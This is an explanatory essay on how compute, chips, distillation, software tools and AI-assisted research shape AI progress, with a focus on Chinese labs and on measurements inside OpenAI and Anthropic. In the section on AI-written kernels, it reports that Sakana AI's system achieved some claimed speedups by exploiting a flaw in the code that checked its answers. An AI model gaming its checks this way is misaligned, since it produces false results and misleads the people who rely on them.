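Chinese models have since lost ground on that index. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the lag could reach nine months, though Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse.

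### What Chinese laboratory leaders have said

Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap with American developers may be "actually widening". Justin Lin, then head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*.

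Lin's complaint fits an argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one good model and still have too few to test many ideas or serve many users. Releasing a competitive model is therefore poor evidence that a company has all the compute it needs.

Chinese developers are also short of money. Analysts at the bank UBS estimate that China's internet leaders made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese start-ups lack compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Some of the compute gap would probably remain even if Washington lifted every restriction.

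### Chips the controls did not stop

Epoch AI found that developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, but described the estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes a US official's visit to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent the servers, worth at least $510 million, to China and showed dummies to the official,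 with stickers peeled from the real machines.

Until November, renting chips was simpler and generally legal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute suited to training its most advanced models. That third equals 1.2 million H100s, or roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

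Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes just from seeing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI.

### How distillation saves compute

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks, records its answers and discards those that fail a check, such as code that doesn't pass its tests. The developer then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. If the stronger model also shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the intermediate steps. The developer can continue with reinforcement learning, starting from a much better model.

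Training on a stronger model's answers saves compute mostly by avoiding failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task once in 1,000 attempts. With reinforcement learning alone, its developer would need about 1,000 attempts to get one success for the model to learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time provides a solution after about two attempts, which run on someone else's chips. A small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

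In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a later report, Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies in five months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that three US agencies have called distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Anthropic competes with these companies and openly favours export controls.

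The messages contain little text compared with pretraining data. At 1,000 tokens each, the 180 million messages would total 180 billion tokens, about half a per cent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. They could still matter greatly in later training, which uses much less text. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the first 16 million exchanges, so copying Claude probably explains little of its success, although it may also have copied other models.

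The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 of those months, or half the lead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving it is like reducing the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4, so distillation helps the Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times as many chips.

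More efficient Chinese methods could also explain why the lag is shorter than 13 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two reasons to doubt this. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese innovations also spread to American laboratories. The second reason seems stronger, because a published method can help a follower at first but stops narrowing the gap once the leader adopts it.

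Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, because a follower can only collect examples of tasks the leader's model can already do. For other tasks, the follower needs its own experiments and reinforcement learning, and therefore its own chips. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let them surpass the frontier. ByteDance has given up distillation and accepted that it will fall behind for now. A follower could in principle pull ahead by learning from several leaders' models and using the compute it saved for original research. No Chinese company has yet pulled ahead on Epoch AI's index.

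### Tighter limits since autumn 2026

Chinese developers now face restrictions on both rented chips and distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less than mathematical ones.

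Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its November release. Sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* partly blame the safeguards against distillation and say the rental rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. One of the sources says Moonshot has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta.

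These delays would be good evidence that compute is a binding constraint for Moonshot, because a person familiar with its operations says capacity inside China could not replace what it lost. They are harder to interpret for Z.ai because it faced both restrictions at once. In Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Chan expects the limits on distillation to slow interim updates soon, and the limits on compute to affect the large pretraining runs behind each new generation.

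Much of the rule's effect depends on enforcement. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore delay compute growth by more than five months, but would probably delay capabilities by less, since followers can still copy leaders.

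### Universities and small companies

Industry produced fewer than 20% of notable AI models before 2006 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to the Stanford figures in Today Headline's *Where AI Is Now*. Academics can still train small models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers about their chips and measured how long various models would take to train on those chips. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 chips in three days. The paper found that four chips could train it in 18 days, using less than half the chip-time.

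Training Pythia-1B on about 300 billion tokens took 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took over 5,000 times as much, though it was a modest run by American standards. At the same pace, the four chips would need about 265 years to train V4-Pro.

Researchers with little hardware have contributed methods that large companies use. The public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model on eight chips produced an optimiser called Muon, which Moonshot adapted to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Researchers can therefore develop important ideas without a large cluster, but they need one to show that those ideas work at the frontier. Similarly, Magic got its best model only after scaling up its efficient recipe.

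Academia is an imperfect test of how a compute shortage affects AI development, because universities also lose researchers to companies that pay more. Giving every university 10,000 chips wouldn't by itself reverse industry's lead.

### Robots and rarely written languages

Robot developers have no equivalent of the web to train on. Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 task demonstrations for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) and tested the trained robots over 15,000 times. Performance in unfamiliar settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Adding demonstrations with the same object or in the same place soon stopped helping.

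In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for robots to learn two tasks and succeed about 90% of the time in new places and with new objects. If every task were that easy, 1,000 tasks would take them 500 afternoons, which a company could easily afford. Most useful work is harder than these tasks, and the robots learned each task separately. But the result suggests that robotics' data shortage is partly a lack of variety, which developers can fix by planning their data collection better.

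The shortage is harder to fix for a language with few writers. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 small models on more than 250 languages for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved a model as much as adding up to 33% more text in the scarce language, and languages with similar grammar helped most. Adding too much made the model worse. A language with a hundredth as much text as English would therefore remain far behind.

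These models had at most 45 million parameters, and the researchers suspected that limited capacity caused the harm, so larger models may learn more from related languages. Even so, this is one of the clearer cases in which data, rather than chips, is the main limit. Developers can rent more chips for a small language at the same price as for English, but they can't get more text by native speakers that way.

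### Does scarcity slow progress or make developers more efficient?

The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, argues that DeepSeek's success shows how developers can adapt to counteract limits on compute. It compares today's rules with Western export controls during the Cold War, which delayed the other side's technology but did not prevent it. Chinese laboratories have indeed stayed within about seven months of the frontier with a sixteenth of the compute, and American companies have adopted some of their efficiency methods.

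But a steady lag doesn't show that the chip shortage had no effect. Chinese laboratories have had help keeping pace, because they could distil American models, read American research and rent American chips. IFP's estimate implies that distillation alone has halved their lag. Scarcity probably pushed them to find efficient methods sooner, but this gave them no lasting advantage, because laboratories with more chips can use the same methods on a larger scale.

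The evidence so far suggests that restrictions delay followers by months if they can still learn from the leaders. The evidence is much weaker on how long the delay would be for a country that had to work alone, since nobody has observed such a case and IFP's 13 months is an extrapolation from past trends. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. He thinks the real test will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

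## How do the tools for building AI develop along with AI systems?

Developers adapt their tools to the models that are succeeding, then design new models around what the tools do well. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Turning an idea into a trained model takes several layers of tools, and a weak layer can make a good idea look like a bad one. The layers also depend on each other. A Chinese laboratory that replaces its Nvidia chips with Huawei's has to change much of its software too, because its programmers wrote it for Nvidia's hardware.

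### The layers between an idea and a trained model

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the arithmetic | Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Huawei's Ascend |
| Kernels | Run one operation, such as a large multiplication, on a particular kind of chip | FlashAttention |
| Frameworks | Turn a description of a network into calls to kernels, and calculate how to adjust each parameter | PyTorch, JAX |
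| Cluster software | Divides a training run among thousands of chips and restarts it after faults | Megatron |
| Data filters | Select the text a model trains on | Programs that rate web pages |
| Tests | Measure what a model can do | MMLU, GDPval |
| Agent software | Lets a model run commands and see the results | Codex, Claude Code |

Before frameworks, a researcher who changed a network's design had to work out by hand how each parameter affected the error. A framework calculates this automatically by recording every operation in the forward pass, then working backwards through the record with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a model with one parameter, w, predicts w × x. If w is 3, x is 2 and the right answer is 5, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 1. The error changes by 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 for each unit of change in the prediction, and the prediction changes by 2 for each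 unit of change in w. Multiplying the two gives 4, so raising w by 0.01 would raise the error by about 0.04. The software therefore lowers w. The same procedure works for billions of parameters.

Cluster software matters more as training runs grow. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software that regularly saved the model's state let Meta resume each time without losing much work. With ten times as many equally reliable chips, a fault would occur about every 19 minutes, and restarting could take up much of the run.

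Agent software works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one that tests a program, and the software runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. Reinforcement-learning environments use the same loop to train models.

### Graphics chips and the networks of 2012

Researchers had most of the mathematics for deep neural networks decades before the networks worked well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the backwards calculation described above, to 1963 and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Early networks ran on CPUs, general-purpose processors that can follow almost any series of instructions but exchange data with memory through a narrow channel. A neural network instead repeats the same simple calculation many times. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result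 of another.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) suited this work because chipmakers had designed them to calculate many pixels of a video game at once. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats, and another a year later that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) identifies AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, as the tipping point. The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one of its GPUs, so its designers split it between two and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. The success of such networks then influenced hardware in turn. Google designed its TPU chips for them, and in 2017 Nvidia began building GPUs with circuits dedicated to multiplying blocks of numbers.

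### Why the Transformer suits these chips

An LSTM processes tokens in order, so a thousand-token text takes a thousand sequential steps. Developers can use more of a chip's capacity by training on many texts at once, but this doesn't reduce the number of steps for each text. A Transformer can process all thousand tokens together during training because the whole text is already available, so only its layers have to run in order. When it generates text, it still has to produce tokens one at a time.

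"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, gave parallel training as a main reason for the design. But the model has to compare each token with every earlier one. A thousand tokens make about half a million pairs, and ten times as many tokens make about a hundred times as many pairs. GPUs could do so many multiplications at once that the benefit of parallel training often outweighed the extra computation. Nvidia later added a "Transformer Engine" to its H100 chip, which speeds up these models by adjusting the precision of the arithmetic.

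The Transformer has advantages besides parallel training. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it needed about one-eighth as many FLOP as an LSTM to reach the same loss. Parallel training can't explain that result, because a FLOP count doesn't depend on how busy the chips are. Hardware may still have contributed to the gap if slow training on today's chips has discouraged researchers from tuning LSTMs.

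### FlashAttention and the cost of moving data

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao and colleagues argued that many earlier attempts to speed up attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens, reduced the arithmetic but ignored the time spent moving data between these memories.

Attention starts with three tables, called queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. It compares every query with every key to get a score, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. For L tokens there are L² scores. The standard method writes the scores to main memory, reads them back, writes the weights and reads those back too. If each row of the three tables has d numbers, the method moves about

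4L² + 4Ld numbers

where 4Ld covers reading the three tables and writing the result.

With 4,096 tokens and 64 numbers per row, the method moves 68 million numbers, or 136 megabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip in 2022, can move about 1.56 terabytes a second to or from its main memory, so the transfer takes 88 microseconds. The main arithmetic takes 4L²d operations, about 4.3 billion, which the chip could finish in 14 microseconds at top speed. The processors would spend most of the time waiting for data.

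FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of scores in main memory. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, compares the block with all the queries, and adds its contribution to the result before loading the next block. If the fast memory holds 65,536 numbers (128 kilobytes), the method can use blocks of 256 rows, so 4,096 tokens make 16 blocks. The chip reads the keys and values once, which moves 2Ld numbers. For each block it also reads the queries, reads the partial result and writes the updated result, which moves another 3Ld. The total is

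(2 + 16 × 3) × 4,096 × 64 ≈ 13 million numbers

or 26 megabytes. Moving them takes 17 microseconds, about a fifth of the time the standard method needs.

The answer is still exact, because a program can calculate a weighted average in parts. Suppose the weights in one block total 2 and its values have a weighted average of 10, while the weights in another block total 6 and its values have a weighted average of 30. The overall average is (2 × 10 + 6 × 30)/8 = 25. FlashAttention keeps running totals like these, so it doesn't need to look up the earlier weights again.

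Other delays in real programs limit how much time FlashAttention saves. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives a typical speed-up of two to three times over standard code, and *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) cites up to 7.6 times for GPT-2. FlashAttention also makes longer texts practical because its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Dao and colleagues, who developed it, proved that no exact method can beat it by more than a constant factor for every size of fast memory. Dao's second version gained speed by dividing the work better among the chip's processors.

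A FLOP count would not show the speedup from FlashAttention. FlashAttention does somewhat more arithmetic during training, because recalculating the attention scores in the backward pass is quicker than fetching them from memory.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. For much of the period before the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems of logical rules. Neural network researchers had to write their programs in lower-level languages, which took much more effort. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because of these tools.

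Hooker expects specialised chips to make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. In 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it was worth the cost only if it would be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on models that already have customers. Her main recent example is the capsule network, which was designed to be better at recognising rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its operations are unlike the large multiplications those chips are built for. *Beyond Moore's Law* raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it, instead of writing one token at a time.

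Nobody knows how well capsule networks would have done on chips designed for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer. Hardware has also sometimes followed research. In 2020, Hooker predicted that chips would soon adapt to two ways of compressing networks that they handled badly at the time. Storing parameters at low precision has since become common, and Nvidia's GB200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but deleting individual parameters in an irregular pattern still saves little time on most chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, which also helps create a market for it.

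The hardware lottery therefore looks like a serious obstacle mainly to ideas that developers can't express as large matrix multiplications. FlashAttention also shows that a better kernel can sometimes remove an idea's disadvantage without a new chip.

### CUDA and its rivals

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for writing general-purpose programs for GPUs, in 2007. Researchers and companies have since written many kernels that run only on Nvidia's chips. Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention in CUDA because they needed precise control over memory, so owners of other chips had to wait for someone to rewrite it for their hardware.

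All of Nvidia's main competitors have alternatives to its CUDA software. AMD's ROCm is similar enough to CUDA that programmers can convert much of their code. Google's XLA translates programs from several frameworks to run on its TPUs, and Huawei has CANN. OpenAI's Triton is a language for writing kernels that can run on chips from more than one company.

Poor software can cancel out the savings from a cheaper chip. Suppose a rival's chip costs 30% less than Nvidia's for the same top speed, but its kernels achieve 25% utilisation while Nvidia's achieve 40%. Each useful operation then costs 0.7 × 40/25 = 1.12 times as much as on Nvidia's chip. If better kernels raised the rival's utilisation to 35%, its operations would be 20% cheaper than Nvidia's.

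A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can afford the engineers to make that improvement. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. CUDA therefore seems to restrict universities and small companies more than the largest developers. AI models that can reliably translate kernels would make switching easier for everyone.

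### AlphaEvolve and AI-written kernels

Kernels are good targets for AI because a computer can check a new version's results and time it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs in this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model proposes changes to some of the better ones. The user supplies an evaluator, which scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the population. AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety so that it doesn't settle on one approach too early.

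*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses in data-centre scheduling, kernels, circuit design and compiler output. Google reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. A new multiplication kernel was 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so these figures imply that the old kernel took up about 5% of training time.

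These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but have little effect on the pace of AI progress, because a laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year gains another 1% in just over two days. AlphaEvolve also depends on people to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and refining their instructions to guide it to valid solutions.

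Gains can be much larger when nobody has optimised the code before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which Claude speeds up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A laboratory's main training code probably leaves much less room for improvement, because its engineers have spent years on it.

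A weak evaluator can produce false gains. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system could make kernels run 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that the system had achieved some of these speedups by exploiting a flaw in the code that checked its answers.

### The dispute over AI in chip design

Chip design includes placement, which means deciding where to put blocks of circuitry so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. In 2020, Hooker suggested that Google's experiments with reinforcement learning for placement might make new chips cheaper to develop. The Google team reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its program could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google later named the program AlphaChip and said it had used it for several generations of its TPU chips.

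Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's AlphaChip and found that older methods usually did better. Google's team replied that the researchers had skipped pretraining on earlier chips and used much less compute. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand in 2024, with an addendum. The dispute is hard to settle because Google trained AlphaChip partly on confidential TPU designs, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is evidence that it is useful, but not that it beats the best alternative.

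Even a clear improvement in the placement of components on a chip would affect training only years later, once the new chips were in use, whereas a new kernel can run on existing chips.

### Models that filter data and grade work

Models also help choose the data that other models learn from. For FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text from 2024, developers had Llama 3-70B rate the educational value of about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a small model to imitate the ratings, used it to score 15 trillion tokens, and kept the 1.3 trillion that scored at least 3. Scoring all the text with Llama 3-70B would have taken about a third as much compute as training it.

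Anthropic uses Claude to review proposed changes to its code. In a test on past changes, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users. Using one model to check another's work is risky when both tend to make the same mistakes. The same risk applies to AI companies' measurements of AI research, since models also do much of that grading.

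### What OpenAI's agents complete unaided

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give more figures from the same update.

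| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and tests | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, uses an AI classifier to examine records of the agents' work, judge whether they succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have taken. It leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes, so the rise since March may not come only from better models.

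An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of a researcher's time, because the researcher also has to check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours, checking takes 20 minutes, and the researcher has to do the whole task after a failure. The average time is then 0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. At a success rate of 25%, the researcher works only about 1.2 times as fast. The real gain could be larger if failed attempts are still useful, or smaller if their errors are hard to find.

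In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on standard benchmarks imply tasks 33 to 41 times as long. His figures fit the view that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, but the companies' data depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate to agents.

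Researchers evidently find agents useful despite the failures. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Hypothetical answers like these are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers would rather lose a given percentage of their staff than the same percentage of their compute.

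People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### What Anthropic measures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. According to the company's securities filing of October 2026, the share had passed 90% in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The second-quarter figure was eight times the 2024 level, and Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

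In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, Anthropic tries to measure research more broadly. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

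Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading the work, or AL4, means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where Claude does large parts under close direction, and none was at AL5. The index measures how people and AI divide the work, so a rise from AL3 to AL4 doesn't show how much faster the work gets done.

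Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by asking models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction. Another Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% for its best in April 2026. The trend is encouraging, but the test included only moments when the human had chosen badly, so it can't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

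### Why much faster coding produces only slightly more software

Outside the AI laboratories, much of the gain from AI coding tools can disappear before a product reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared their output before and after. Coding activity, measured by saved changes to code, rose 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

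Amdahl's law explains how this can happen. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 30% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.37 times. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.43 times.

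| Share of the work that speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Demirer and colleagues' figures fit the formula if coding takes about 36% of the work behind a release, since making that share 2.8 times faster would raise output by 30%. Their own explanation is similar in that human work limits output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that extra AI adds little output unless human effort also increases.

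Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of each kind of work, but when coding takes less effort, people also do things they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Fixes like these make a service more reliable without necessarily leading to more releases.

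### How much has AI sped up progress at Anthropic?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. On the company's capability index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

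Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both claims could be right if the extra money went to staff, data or experiments, but then AI's contribution would be smaller than METR estimates.

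Anthropic's employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered their answers very weak evidence. But even if the answers were accurate, Amdahl's law implies that overall progress would speed up by much less. If half the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

A small change in the share of work that AI speeds up makes a large difference to the speed-up needed to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times as much help from AI as it was then getting. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as speeding labour up about 40-fold, and guesses that fivefold would be enough. In Amdahl's formula, a 40-fold speed-up doubles the pace if it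 applies to 51% of the work, and a fivefold speed-up does so if it applies to 62.5%. No published measurement of AI research is precise enough to distinguish between these two shares.

Coding's share of the work also shrinks as the tools improve. In the example where coding takes 30% of the work and becomes ten times faster, it then takes only about 4% of the new total time. Further progress depends almost entirely on the other tasks, such as choosing experiments, reviewing code and waiting for results. Better models could speed up choosing experiments and reviewing code, but experiments still need chips to run on. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as the other obstacles shrink.

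## Could automated research get round a shortage of compute?

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a laboratory's pace would no longer depend on hiring. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Those copies could look for better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating in this way without more hardware.

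The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas on chips. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and no new chips might simply have a longer queue of experiments. The automated researchers also need chips to run on. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

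### How much compute goes to experiments

Experimental compute is compute spent on trying out ideas rather than on the final training of a product. Denain and Wu estimate that roughly 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute did not go to final training runs. Much of that 90%, though not all, went to experiments.

The split is a rough estimate. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded a $1 billion charge for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI guessed two years, for a full research cost of $2 billion, and added this to the $3 billion because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model. For GPT-4.5, the low estimates of cluster size, duration and price multiply to about $130 million, and the high ones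 to about $1.2 billion.

These shares are also based on spending rather than the number of operations. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs or after a crash, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even if they accounted for 25% of operations, most research compute would still go to something else.

### How far can labour replace compute?

Both sides of the dispute use a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Write K for experimental compute, L for research labour by people and AI, and Y for the pace of software progress, each equal to 1 today. With equal weights on the two inputs,

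Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

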